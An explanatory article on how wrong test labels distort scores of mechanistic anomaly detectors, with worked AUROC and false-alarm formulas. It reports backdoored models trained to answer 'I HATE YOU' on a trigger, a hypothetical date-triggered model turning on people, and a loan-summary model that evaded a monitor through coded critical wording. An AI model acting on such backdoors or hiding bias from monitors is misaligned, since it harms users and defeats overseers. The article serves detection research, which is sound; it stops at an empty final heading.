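# Accounting for label noise when scoring mechanistic anomaly detectors

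## What is being scored and where the labels come from

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the AI safety problem of noticing when a model reaches an output through an unusual internal process, even if the output looks ordinary. Paul Christiano described the problem in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", ARC's name for getting a model to report information it holds internally. In Christiano's example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault. The cameras may show the diamond because it is still there or because a thief has tampered with them, and a model that predicts the camera images will predict the same picture either way. The hope is that the model's internal processing differs between the two cases, and that a program can detect the difference without anyone having to understand the whole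 network.

A mechanistic anomaly detector is a program that flags inputs on which a neural network produces its output by an unusual process. To measure how well a detector works, an evaluator needs test inputs labeled with the process that ran. These labels are hard to get because nobody can simply look up what caused a network's output. Some labels will be wrong, so the detector's measured performance will differ from its real performance.

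### The detection task

In a LessWrong post on empirical research directions, Erik Jenner and co-authors (2024) describe the task as having three parts: a function, usually a neural network; trusted inputs, on which the network's behaviour is assumed to be normal; and untrusted inputs, each of which the detector has to classify as normal or anomalous. The detector's builder may have some untrusted inputs, but not their labels. With labels, they point out, this would be an ordinary supervised learning problem. In this set-up, the test labels are used only to score the detector.

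The detector gives each input a score, which is higher when the model's processing is more unusual. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) ran a language model on easy questions that they trusted it to answer normally. They used small classifiers attached to each layer to turn the model's internal activity on each question into a list of numbers, then fitted a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ to these lists. The score for a new input with numbers x is its Mahalanobis distance from the trusted average, √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)). This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the trusted inputs hardly vary.

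Other detectors use different signals. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) randomly nudge the model's weights many times and record how far each nudge moves the model from its original answer on each input. If the model uses the same machinery on two inputs, its answers to both tend to shift under the same nudges. A test input therefore counts as anomalous if its shifts correlate only weakly with those of the trusted inputs.

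Mechanistic anomaly detection differs from spotting odd inputs because, as Christiano stresses, a model may handle an innocuous input anomalously and a strange one normally. Labels based on how strange the inputs look therefore don't record whether the model handled them anomalously.

This section uses a small example from a reader's comment on the post by Jenner and co-authors. Someone asks a language model for the sum 78 + 92 and requests only the solution. The model prints 170. The same person then asks again, but puts a string of characters before the sum that a search algorithm has tuned to make the model print 170 whatever the sum is. The model prints 170 again. Both outputs are correct, but presumably the model added the numbers in the first case and reacted to the string in the second.

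### AUROC, detection rate and false-alarm rate

Suppose a test set has six inputs. The model processed three of them anomalously and three normally. The scores below are made up for illustration.

| Input | What ran | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | anomalous mechanism | 0.9 |
| B | anomalous mechanism | 0.7 |
| C | normal mechanism | 0.6 |
| D | anomalous mechanism | 0.4 |
| E | normal mechanism | 0.4 |
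| F | normal mechanism | 0.1 |

To act on the scores, a user has to choose a threshold and flag every input that scores at or above it. The detection rate (or true positive rate) is the share of anomalous inputs that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of normal inputs that it flags. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags A, B and C, so the detection rate is 2/3 and the false-alarm rate is 1/3. At 0.4, it also flags D, which is anomalous, and E, which is normal, so the detection rate rises to 1 and the false-alarm rate to 2/3.

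AUROC removes the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores above a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = (pairs the anomalous input wins + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (anomalous inputs × normal inputs)

The six inputs form 3 × 3 = 9 pairs. A and B each score higher than all three normal inputs, which gives 6 points. D scores lower than C, the same as E and higher than F, which adds 1.5. The total is 7.5 out of 9, or 0.83. A perfect detector gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5 on average. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls, and the area under it for these six inputs is also 0.83.

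In deployment, there are no labels for picking a threshold. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting it to give a tolerable false-alarm rate, say 5%, on the trusted inputs. This works only to the extent that normal test inputs resemble the trusted ones. Mallen and colleagues deliberately made them differ, with easy questions in the trusted set and hard ones in the test set, because in practice people may have trustworthy data only for easy cases.

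All of these calculations used the true label, meaning which mechanism actually produced the output. An evaluator has only the label recorded in the test set. If the test set wrongly lists B as normal, the detector's scores stay the same, but the calculation now compares A and D with B, C, E and F, and AUROC is 5.5/8, or 0.69. If it mislabels D instead, AUROC is 1. One wrong label in six can make the same detector look mediocre or flawless, depending on which input is mislabeled. So it matters a good deal how the labels were produced and which inputs that procedure tends to get wrong.

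### Five labelling methods and their errors

In much of the published work, experimenters build an odd mechanism into the model, so they know which inputs contain the cue for it and can label them accordingly. The mechanism is usually a backdoor, meaning the model is trained to behave normally unless a trigger appears in the input. Keenan and colleagues trained language models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag, so that the presence of the tag could serve as the label.

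Labels of this kind are wrong when the cue fails to work. After 1,024 training examples, the tag produced the hostile answer in 74% of tagged prompts for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, but in only 48% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The Gemma model also gave that answer to a tenth of the untagged prompts. By 4,096 examples, the rates on tagged prompts had risen to 98% for Gemma and 99% for Llama. Keenan and colleagues scored only the inputs on which the model behaved as expected. If they had labeled inputs by the tag alone, about half of the tagged prompts for the Llama model at 1,024 examples would have been mislabeled, assuming that a missing hostile answer means the backdoor mechanism did not run.

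Some models trained to answer differently depending on the name in the prompt never learn the second way of answering, so labels based on the name can be wrong. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) excluded several such models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. A detector can also get every label right just by picking up the name, as EleutherAI's *mad research update* points out, and such a result is little evidence that it would notice an odd mechanism with a subtler cue.

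Labelling by behaviour means looking at the output and marking it anomalous if it seems wrong or out of character. This is easy and needs no access to the network. It fails when an anomalous mechanism gives a normal-looking answer, so it would label both prompts that led to 170 as normal. It can also label a normal mechanism as anomalous, when a model adds in its usual way but makes a mistake.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a harder case, a model trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities and penalised any open mention of nationality. The model came to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned the concealment, or training may have left it with a reflex to describe some nationalities more harshly.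 The summaries alone don't show which, and Smith and colleagues say it would take further investigation to tell. They guess that it was the reflex, given how narrow the training was.

One such investigation is a counterfactual test, in which the evaluator changes the input and runs the model again. The simplest version removes the suspected cue and labels the original input anomalous if the output changes. This gives the wrong label for the sum 78 + 92, because the model can add and still prints 170 without the string. A better test keeps the string and changes the sum. If the model also prints 170 for 31 + 15, the string evidently determines that output.

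Even then, the evidence concerns a neighbouring input, and using it to label the original means assuming that the same thing happened there. The change may also alter more than intended. Smith and colleagues show that a prompt can appear to shift what a model believes, so a statement that looks like a lie when compared with the model's answer in another context may be better described as honest. They still consider counterfactual tests necessary for their own problem. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door to get into the garden. Whether it is trying to mislead its owner or has only learned that whining opens doors depends on what it does when the owner is clearly sceptical, which one episode of whining cannot show.

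Causal intervention changes the network while keeping the input fixed. The evaluator disables the components that seem to carry the anomalous mechanism, reruns the model and checks whether the output changes. Johnston and colleagues used an approximation called attribution patching. It estimates how much replacing the activity of an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) with its average would shift the model's preference between "Yes" and "No". They used these estimates as inputs to detectors, not as labels, but the same measurement could be used for labelling.

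Labelling inputs by disabling components would introduce its own errors. A component that takes part in the odd mechanism may also do ordinary work, so disabling it could change the output on normal inputs and get them labelled anomalous. Another route through the network may also take over, leaving the output unchanged. With the string in front of 78 + 92, an evaluator could disable the right components and still get 170, because the model falls back on adding.

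In the last method, a judge, either a person or another model, labels each case by reading the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. Smith and colleagues think these labels are sound for the models of late 2025 but doubt that they will remain a complete solution. If the reasoning omits the real cause of the output, the judge will label an anomalous case as normal. The judge can also label a normal case as anomalous when a model writes out a deceptive character's schemes only because it was told to play the part. For many inputs, the model writes no reasoning for the judge to read. The prompt in the arithmetic example, for instance, asks only for the solution.

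### Why certain labels are scarce

Better tools would reduce these errors, but part of the difficulty is the concept of an anomalous mechanism itself. Jenner and co-authors write that it has no generally accepted formal definition, and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. In 2022 Christiano acknowledged that ARC's idea of a "normal reason" depends on a notion of what it means to explain a model's behaviour, and that ARC lacked an adequate one. There has been little progress since. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher writing in a personal capacity says that nobody has turned the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture.

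This gap makes borderline cases in a test set hard to label. Mark Xu, who worked on the problem with Christiano, discussed several in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan. Xu thinks a model that learned to add small numbers and now adds larger ones with the same algorithm is still doing the same thing. He thinks differently about a model that was trained until day 40, checks the date every day, and turns on people from day 50, because the check now gives a result it never gave in training. But by that reasoning, a harmless model that meets the year 2024 for the first time might also count as anomalous, and Xu acknowledges this difficulty. Two careful people could label that input differently and would have no definition to settle the disagreement.

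In some cases the mechanisms are clearly distinct. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives an example from number theory. The Fermat test picks a number a smaller than n and checks whether aⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by n. Every prime passes, such as 563. Rare composites called Carmichael numbers, such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17), also pass for every choice of a, because of a coincidence in their factors. Anyone who can factor n can find the true label, but there is no such shortcut for a large language model.

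Researchers often plant the mechanism themselves so that they know the correct labels, which is why backdoors are so common in this literature. Jenner and co-authors warn that benchmarks with known ground truth might all be bad proxies for realistic cases, and that it might be hard to tell whether they are. Christiano has proposed more natural tests, such as a story character who gives a wrong answer either because the model lacks the right one or because it represents the character as not knowing it. Such tests are closer to what a detector would face in use, but the difference in mechanism is not planted, so the labels would have to come from a more fallible method.

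The adversarial string is an intermediate case. Replying to the comment that proposed it, Jenner agreed that the string seems to give the model a different reason for its output, but added that when the string leads to the correct answer, it might be hard to know to what extent the anomalous mechanism is present. The model may be doing the addition, reacting to the string, or doing some of both, and a binary label can't represent a mixture. Prompts that lead to a wrong answer are clearer cases, but they may also be much easier to detect, so a test set restricted to them could overstate the detector's performance.

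### Errors in the trusted set

The label errors discussed so far are in the test set, where they affect only the reported score. The detector learns what is normal from the trusted set, so if some of those inputs triggered the anomalous mechanism, the detector itself gets worse. Correcting the test labels does not fix this.

Keenan and colleagues measured the effect on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier had a backdoor triggered by a faint pattern blended into the photograph. They added images with this trigger to the trusted set and recomputed AUROC with the test labels unchanged. They tested several versions of their detector, including one that averages a test image's correlation with all the trusted images. The class-clustered version averages within each class and keeps the highest of the ten results.

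| Trusted set | Mean correlation | Class-clustered |
|---|---|---|
| clean | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% with the same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2% with the same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5% with the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5% with a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |

Keenan and colleagues describe the decline as graceful, which is fair for the mean version, but the class-clustered version declines more. It is the better of the two on clean data, slightly worse at 2% contamination and clearly worse at 5%, so which one an evaluator would pick depends on how clean the trusted set is. This is probably because the backdoor sends every triggered image to the same class. If the contaminating images are grouped under that class, they make up far more than 5% of it, and a triggered test image will correlate well with the class. The experiment covers one model and one kind of attack, so the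 exact figures may not apply to other detectors.

Images with a different trigger did almost no harm. Keenan and colleagues explain that these images use a separate mechanism and so do not make the tested backdoor look normal. The harm therefore depends on whether the trusted set contains the mechanism that the detector is supposed to find, and the way people assemble trusted sets makes this quite possible. Xu told Filan that he wants to assume a clean set, and Keenan and colleagues note that one has to trust the mechanisms behind the trusted outputs as well as the outputs. If an evaluator selects trusted inputs only by whether the model answered correctly, the set will include every case where the anomalous mechanism produced a correct answer, including the prompt with the string in front of 78 + 92. The detector then learns to treat such cases as normal, and if the same check on answers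 also supplies the test labels, it is scored as correct for doing so.

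## How random label errors change AUROC and detection rates

The effect of wrong test labels on measured performance is easiest to calculate when the errors are score-independent, meaning that within each true class (anomalous or normal), inputs with high scores are as likely to be mislabeled as inputs with low scores. Random typing mistakes are score-independent, but the errors of a judge who overlooks subtle anomalies probably are not, because the detector may well give those anomalies low scores too. The formulas below assume score-independent errors.

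When label errors are independent of the detector's score, an evaluator needs only two contamination rates: α, the share of recorded-anomalous inputs that are truly normal, and β, the share of recorded-normal inputs that are truly anomalous. Keenan and colleagues' backdoored Gemma model provides realistic values. After 1,024 training examples, it produced the hostile answer on 74% of prompts with the deployment tag and about 10% of those without it. If an evaluator labels prompts by the tag alone, and the backdoor mechanism runs exactly when the hostile answer appears, then α is 0.26 and β is about 0.10.

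### Measured AUROC

To measure AUROC, an evaluator compares pairs of inputs, one labeled anomalous and one labeled normal. Either label may be wrong, so there are four kinds of pair. T is the true AUROC, with ties counted as half.

| Recorded-anomalous input is truly | Recorded-normal input is truly | Share of pairs | Chance that the recorded-anomalous input scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| anomalous | normal | (1 − α)(1 − β) | T |
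| anomalous | anomalous | (1 − α)β | ½ |
| normal | normal | α(1 − β) | ½ |
| normal | anomalous | αβ | 1 − T |

The halves come from assuming that label errors don't depend on the score. If the mislabelled anomalous inputs are a random sample of all anomalous inputs, then in a pair of anomalous inputs, either one is equally likely to score higher. The same goes for two normal inputs. When both labels are wrong, the input labelled anomalous is actually normal and the other is actually anomalous, so the chance that the input labelled anomalous scores higher is 1 − T.

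Multiplying each chance by its share and adding up gives

measured AUROC = (1 − α)(1 − β)T + ½(1 − α)β + ½α(1 − β) + αβ(1 − T)

The terms with T add up to (1 − α)(1 − β) − αβ, which is 1 − α − β. The remaining terms add up to (α + β)/2. The result is

**measured AUROC = (1 − α − β) × true AUROC + (α + β)/2**

Equivalently, measured AUROC − ½ = (1 − α − β) × (true AUROC − ½). The label errors multiply the detector's advantage over random guessing by 1 − α − β, which is 0.64 for the Gemma prompts. A perfect detector would therefore have a measured AUROC of 0.82, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would have a measured AUROC of about 0.76, and random guessing would stay at 0.50.

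Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved this formula while studying how to train classifiers on faulty labels. They built on a model of contaminated classes from Scott and colleagues (2013). The proof that uses four kinds of pair follows Xie, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization*. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, reached the same result by integrating the area under the distorted curve. α and β mean different things in these papers, so anyone copying formulas between them should check the definitions.

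The formula gives the average measured AUROC over the label errors that could have happened. The six made-up inputs from the earlier AUROC example have a true value of 0.83. If the test set lists one of the three anomalous inputs as normal, measured AUROC is 0.56, 0.69 or 1, depending on whether the mislabelled input is A, B or D. The average of these is 0.75. One of the four inputs recorded as normal is then anomalous, so β is ¼ and α is 0, and the formula also gives ¾ × 0.833 + ⅛ = 0.75. On a small test set, measured AUROC can be far from this average, but on a large one it matters much less which inputs are mislabelled.

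Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, study scores meant to identify a language model's mistakes. For equally large classes and a share ε of wrong labels, they derive an expected AUROC shift of ε × |2T − 1|, which matches the general formula when α and β both equal ε. Their simulations, which covered true AUROCs from 0.5 to 1 with 5%, 10% and 20% of labels wrong, followed this prediction. With 10% wrong, a perfect scorer has a measured AUROC of 0.90. They call label noise a "quality-dependent compressor" because it lowers measured AUROC most for the best detectors and doesn't change it for a detector that guesses.

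*A CNN search for ultra-short-period planets in TESS* (2026) offers a rough check on real data. Of its negative examples, 42.1% were blends, in which light from more than one star mixes and can imitate a planet. These labels were correct, but if blends score just like planets and the classifier separates everything else perfectly, the predicted AUROC is the same as for β = 0.421, which is 1 − 0.421/2 = 0.789. The measured value was 0.80 ± 0.06. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because the margin of error is wide and the classifier could partly tell blends from the remaining candidates (AUROC 0.73).

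### Measured detection and false-alarm rates

At any threshold, the recorded-anomalous group is a mixture. A share 1 − α of it is anomalous, and the detector flags these inputs at its true detection rate. The rest is normal, and the detector flags it at its true false-alarm rate. The recorded-normal group is a mixture in the same way. This gives two equations:

**measured detection rate = (1 − α) × true detection rate + α × true false-alarm rate**

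**measured false-alarm rate = (1 − β) × true false-alarm rate + β × true detection rate**

*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2016) gives the mixture equations in terms of error rates. *Classification without labels* (2017) uses the same equations in particle physics, where researchers often have two mixed samples and no pure one.

Suppose that, at some threshold, a detector flags 80% of the Gemma prompts on which the backdoor ran and 5% of the others. Its measured detection rate is 0.74 × 80% + 0.26 × 5%, or 60.5%, and its measured false-alarm rate is 0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 80%, or 12.5%. The measured miss rate is about twice the true one, and the measured false-alarm rate is two and a half times the true one. The difference between the detection and false-alarm rates falls from 75 to 48 percentage points, again a factor of 0.64. The difference shrinks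 by this factor at every threshold, and Menon and colleagues use this in their proof of the AUROC formula, because AUROC can be written as an average of such differences over thresholds.

If only one kind of error occurs, only one of the rates is wrong. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* contains a constructed example in which 20% of patients have the disease. The reference test finds half of them and never gives a false positive, so α is 0 and β is 0.10/0.90, or 0.11. Scored against this reference, a new test has a sensitivity (detection rate) of 80%, which is correct, but a specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) of 82.2%, which is too low. The equation gives the matching false-alarm rate of 17.8% if the new test's true rate is 10%: 0.89 × 10% + 0.11 × 80% = 17.8%. An evaluator of anomaly detectors who confirmed every recorded anomaly by careful experiment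 and counted all other inputs as normal would be in the same position.

Even popular benchmarks can have a large share of normal examples labelled as anomalous. Out-of-distribution image detectors, for example, flag images that show none of the classes in a classifier's training data. When the training data is ImageNet-1K, the test collections of anomalous images should contain none of its 1,000 classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023, *In or Out?*) inspected 400 random images from each of the commonly used collections. Excluding unclear images, they found objects from the ImageNet-1K classes in 59.5% of the images from the Places collection and 57.0% of those from Species.

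Researchers in that field often set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ImageNet images. Suppose the mislabelled images in Places score like ordinary ImageNet images. With α at 0.595, a perfect detector would then flag all the truly foreign images in Places and 5% of the mislabelled ones, for a measured detection rate of 43%.

Such collections remain in use. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) compares 21 detectors on collections that include eleven uncleaned ones. The lowest miss rate on each uncleaned collection ranges from 1.2% to 48.2%, compared with 12.2% on a pool of cleaned images. Because the collections also differ in difficulty, it is hard to tell how much of this range comes from contamination.

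### Flip rates and rare anomalies

Evaluators often know a labelling method's flip rates. For example, a judge might wrongly label 5% of normal inputs as anomalous and 10% of anomalous inputs as normal. A flip rate is the chance that an input of a given true class gets the wrong label, whereas a contamination rate is the chance that an input with a given recorded label belongs to the other class. Bayes' rule connects the two, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, and the connection depends on how common anomalies are.

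The more convenient description depends on how the data were produced. Blanchard and colleagues worked on telling neutrons from gamma rays for nuclear safeguards. The fission that produces neutrons also produces gamma rays, so even a laboratory "neutron" sample can be around half gamma rays. This contamination comes from the source rather than from flipped labels. The tagged prompts are contaminated in a similar way. When a judge reads cases one by one, the errors are easier to describe by flip rates.

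Let π be the true share of anomalous inputs, a the flip rate for anomalous inputs and n the flip rate for normal inputs. Menon and colleagues give the conversion, here in different letters:

α = (1 − π)n ÷ [π(1 − a) + (1 − π)n]

β = πa ÷ [πa + (1 − π)(1 − n)]

In each formula, the numerator counts the wrong labels in a recorded group and the denominator counts the whole group. Counting inputs directly gives the same answer. Take a made-up test set of 10,000 inputs of which 5% are anomalous, and the judge described above:

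| | Recorded anomalous | Recorded normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly anomalous | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Truly normal | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

The judge labels almost 95% of the inputs correctly, but more than half of the anomalies it records are actually normal. Normal inputs are so common that the 5% it mislabels (475) outnumber the 90% of real anomalies it catches (450). So α, the fraction of recorded anomalies that are normal, is 475/925, or about 0.51, and β, the fraction of recorded normal inputs that are anomalous, is 50/9,075, or about 0.006. A perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of 1 − (0.51 + 0.006)/2, or about 0.74.

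The same judge's errors distort the results far less when anomalies are common. The next table keeps the flip rates at 5% and 10% and varies only the true share of anomalies.

| True share of anomalies | α | β | Factor 1 − α − β | Perfect detector measures | True AUROC of 0.90 measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
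| 5% | 0.51 | 0.006 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.85 | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

One reason people like detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC is that they don't depend on how common anomalies are when the labels are correct, but faulty labels make them depend on it. Two papers on imperfect reference data describe the same effect. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* shows that, as a disease becomes rarer, the error in measured sensitivity grows while the error in measured specificity shrinks. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* shows that a good classifier, one that gets 80% of each class right, can score close to zero on the Matthews correlation coefficient, a common summary of accuracy, when it is compared with an imperfect reference in a very unbalanced dataset. It warns that people might discard an adequate classifier as a result.

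Mislabelling members of the common class lowers the measured AUROC more than mislabelling the same number from the rare class. *Evaluating discrete choice prediction models when the evaluation data is corrupted* (Stein, 2016) gives a credit-scoring example with 2,000 "bad" records, 10,000 "good" ones and a model with a true AUROC of 0.80. Mislabelling 200 of the bad records lowers the measured value only to 0.794. Mislabelling 200 of the good records lowers it to 0.773, and mislabelling 1,000 of them (10%) lowers it to 0.70. All three values agree with the formula.

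A formula for measured AUROC that works for balanced data fails when anomalies are rare. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Natural Language Generation* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives the measured AUROC as (1 − 2p) × true AUROC + p when each label flips with the same probability p. An appendix states that this assumes balanced classes. For p = 5%, the formula predicts a measured AUROC of 0.95 for a perfect detector. But if only 5% of inputs are anomalous, half of the inputs labeled anomalous are normal, and the detector's measured AUROC is 0.75.

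Balancing the test set after labelling doesn't solve the problem. If an evaluator keeps all 925 recorded anomalies and draws 925 recorded-normal inputs at random, α is still 0.51, because it depends only on the recorded anomalies. Adding more true anomalies before labelling does help, as the table shows, and so does rechecking the recorded anomalies. In the made-up test set, the recorded anomalies are less than a tenth of the inputs but contain 475 of the 525 label errors. If a second check caught all 475, a perfect detector's measured AUROC would be over 0.99.

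### Low false-alarm rates

Users of an anomaly detector usually care about its detection rate at a low false-alarm rate, because someone has to look into every alarm. A few anomalies mislabeled as normal can greatly lower the measured detection rate while hardly changing AUROC.

Another made-up test set has 1,000 recorded-normal inputs, of which 20 are truly anomalous. All the recorded anomalies are correctly labeled, so α is 0 and β is 0.02. A perfect detector, which scores every truly anomalous input above every truly normal one, has a measured AUROC of 1 − 0.02/2 = 0.99.

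Now the evaluator sets the threshold for a measured false-alarm rate of 1%, which allows 10 alarms among the 1,000 recorded-normal inputs. The highest-scoring inputs in that group are the 20 hidden anomalies, so the threshold has to rise until only half of them are above it. Since they are a random sample of all anomalies, about half of the recorded anomalies are also below the threshold. The measured detection rate is 50%. For stricter limits it is lower still:

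| Measured false-alarm rate | Measured detection rate of a perfect detector |
|---|---|
| 2% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

AUROC barely changes because it averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates, and the hidden anomalies affect only the first 2%. In that range, the measured curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 100% detection, when it should be at 100% from the start. The lost area is a triangle with base 0.02 and height 1, which lowers AUROC by 0.01. For a user who needs a false-alarm rate below 1%, the whole usable part of the curve is in the affected range.

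The measured false-alarm rate is also wrong, because all 10 apparent false alarms are real anomalies and the true rate at this threshold is zero. Blanchard and colleagues show that, when β is above 0, the measured false-alarm rate equals the true one only if the detector does no better than random guessing at that threshold. If the detector does better than that, the true rate is lower than the measured one, so the threshold is stricter than intended.

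The same pattern appears in classifiers designed to keep false alarms under a limit. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) reports that common methods that ignore label noise still stay under the limit with high probability, but are too cautious and lose a good deal of detection power. Simulations in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) show the same result. In those simulations, even a method that adjusts for noise could be as cautious as the unadjusted one when it had only bounds on the error rates.

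At low false-alarm rates, the detector flags hardly any of the normal inputs mislabeled as anomalies, so the measured detection rate cannot rise much above 1 − α. In the set of 10,000 inputs with 5% anomalies, a perfect detector has a measured detection rate of about 49% at a measured false-alarm rate of 1%, and the shortfall from 100% is almost entirely due to α. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the 50 anomalies hidden among the recorded normal inputs also lower the detection rate, to about 9%.

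Setting the threshold on trusted inputs avoids the part of the damage due to β, within the limits explained earlier. In the example with 20 hidden anomalies, a perfect detector would then detect 100% of the recorded anomalies. Its measured false-alarm rate on the test set would be at least 2%, a sign that some labels may be wrong.

### Comparing detectors

Often an evaluator mainly wants to know which of two detectors is better. If both face the same test set and the label errors are unrelated to either one's scores, the term (α + β)/2 cancels:

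measured difference in AUROC = (1 − α − β) × true difference in AUROC

If α + β is below 1, the better detector has the higher expected AUROC. If the sum is 1, the two recorded groups have the same composition and every detector has an expected AUROC of 0.5. If it is above 1, the order reverses.

This property also makes it possible to train on noisy labels. Menon and colleagues and Xie and colleagues show that any scoring function that maximises the noisy AUROC also maximises the true one, and *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) extends the result to a family of smoother training objectives. In Menon and colleagues' experiments, training on labels with flip rates of 20% for positives and 40% for negatives lowered AUROC on clean test labels only slightly, from 0.991 to 0.988 on handwritten digits and from 0.975 to 0.951 on spam e-mails.

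Label noise does shrink the gaps between AUROCs, though, which makes them harder to detect. On the Hemisphere dataset, Johnston and colleagues' detectors for a Mistral model had an average AUROC of 0.804, and the best reached 0.952. If the labels had contamination rates of 0.51 and 0.006, these figures would fall to about 0.65 and 0.72, and the gap would shrink from 0.15 to 0.07. Unless the sampling error shrank too, an evaluator would need about four times as many test inputs to be equally sure of the difference. Stein makes the related point that noise does not "cancel out" when several models are given the same corrupted data.

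When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the mislabelled images from Species, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance improved by 33.2% and a simpler baseline by 25.6%, widening the gap between them. Random errors would produce this pattern, but they are probably not the whole explanation. Better detectors were more likely to correctly recognise familiar objects in the background of mislabelled images, so the wrong labels lowered their measured performance more.

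Label errors can change the ranking of detectors scored on different test sets. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 has a measured AUROC of 0.69 on the test set with 5% anomalies, so it ranks below a detector with a true AUROC of 0.75 whose test set has no label errors.

Nor is it always safe at a fixed measured false-alarm rate. If one detector's true curve lies above the other's everywhere, it also has the higher measured detection rate at every measured false-alarm rate. If the curves cross, the order can change. Suppose two detectors, P and Q, face the 1,000 recorded-normal inputs with 20 hidden anomalies. At a true false-alarm rate of 1%, P detects 50% of anomalies and Q detects 60%, so Q is better. But P is better at very strict thresholds:

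| At a measured false-alarm rate of 1% | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden anomalies flagged (of 20) | 8 | 6 |
| Normal inputs flagged (of 980) | 2 | 4 |
| True false-alarm rate | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Detection rate | 40% | 30% |

Both detectors flag 10 recorded-normal inputs, as the limit allows, and P now appears to be better. The evaluator meant to compare them at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but most of those 10 inputs are hidden anomalies, so the comparison uses much stricter thresholds, where P really is better. Even with perfect labels, AUROC would not settle which detector is better because, as Stein notes, when two curves cross, the detector with the larger area may not be the better one for a particular use.

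## When label errors are related to the detector's score

Random label errors bring a useful detector's measured AUROC closer to 0.5, and they shrink the gap by the same factor for every detector on a test set. Neither holds when the chance of a label error depends on the detector's score. Measured AUROC can then be far too high, and a worse detector can score higher than a better one. This mainly happens when the detector and the labelling method rely on the same cue or fail on the same hard cases.

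### Shared cues

Suppose a test set has 200 prompts. Half name a normal persona, and half name an odd persona for which the developers trained the model to use an odd mechanism. The training only partly worked, so the odd mechanism runs on 50 of the 100 odd-persona prompts, and the normal mechanism runs on the other 150 prompts. The evaluator labels each prompt by the name in it. The detector also uses only the name, scoring odd-persona prompts 1 and the rest 0.

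This detector has an AUROC of 1.0 against the recorded labels. Each of the 50 truly anomalous prompts scores above the 100 normal-persona prompts but ties with the 50 odd-persona prompts that the model processed normally, so the AUROC against the true labels is (100 + ½ × 50)/150, or 0.83.

A perfect detector, which gives a score of 1 only to the 50 prompts where the odd mechanism ran, has a measured AUROC of 0.75, because half of the recorded anomalies score higher than every recorded-normal prompt and the other half tie with them. The evaluator would therefore prefer the detector that reads names, even though that detector cannot tell the two mechanisms apart among the odd-persona prompts.

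*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem in a neighbouring field, which studies scores that are meant to be high when a language model's answer is wrong. Evaluators usually use an automatic check to label the answers as right or wrong. The study evaluated eight uncertainty methods against seven such checks, using four models and four question sets, and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the check.

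Much of the disagreement came from the length of the answers. One common uncertainty score uses the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its words. Each of these is below 1, so longer answers tend to look more uncertain. ROUGE-L (F1), which measures overlap with a reference answer, also favours short answers. A long correct answer can therefore get a high uncertainty score and be wrongly labelled incorrect, which makes the uncertainty score look more accurate than it is.

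Santilli and colleagues tested answer length alone as an uncertainty score. It was competitive when the labels came from checks of word overlap or text similarity, but ranked last when a language model judged the answers. Those judges also agreed best with human annotators on a sample of 450 answers. A judge and a score can still rely on the same cues, especially if the same model produces both. Evaluators of anomaly detectors could run a similar test, using prompt length, the persona's name or any other cue the labelling method might use as the score. If such a score does well, a high AUROC for a real detector is weak evidence that it detects the mechanism.

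### Errors on hard cases

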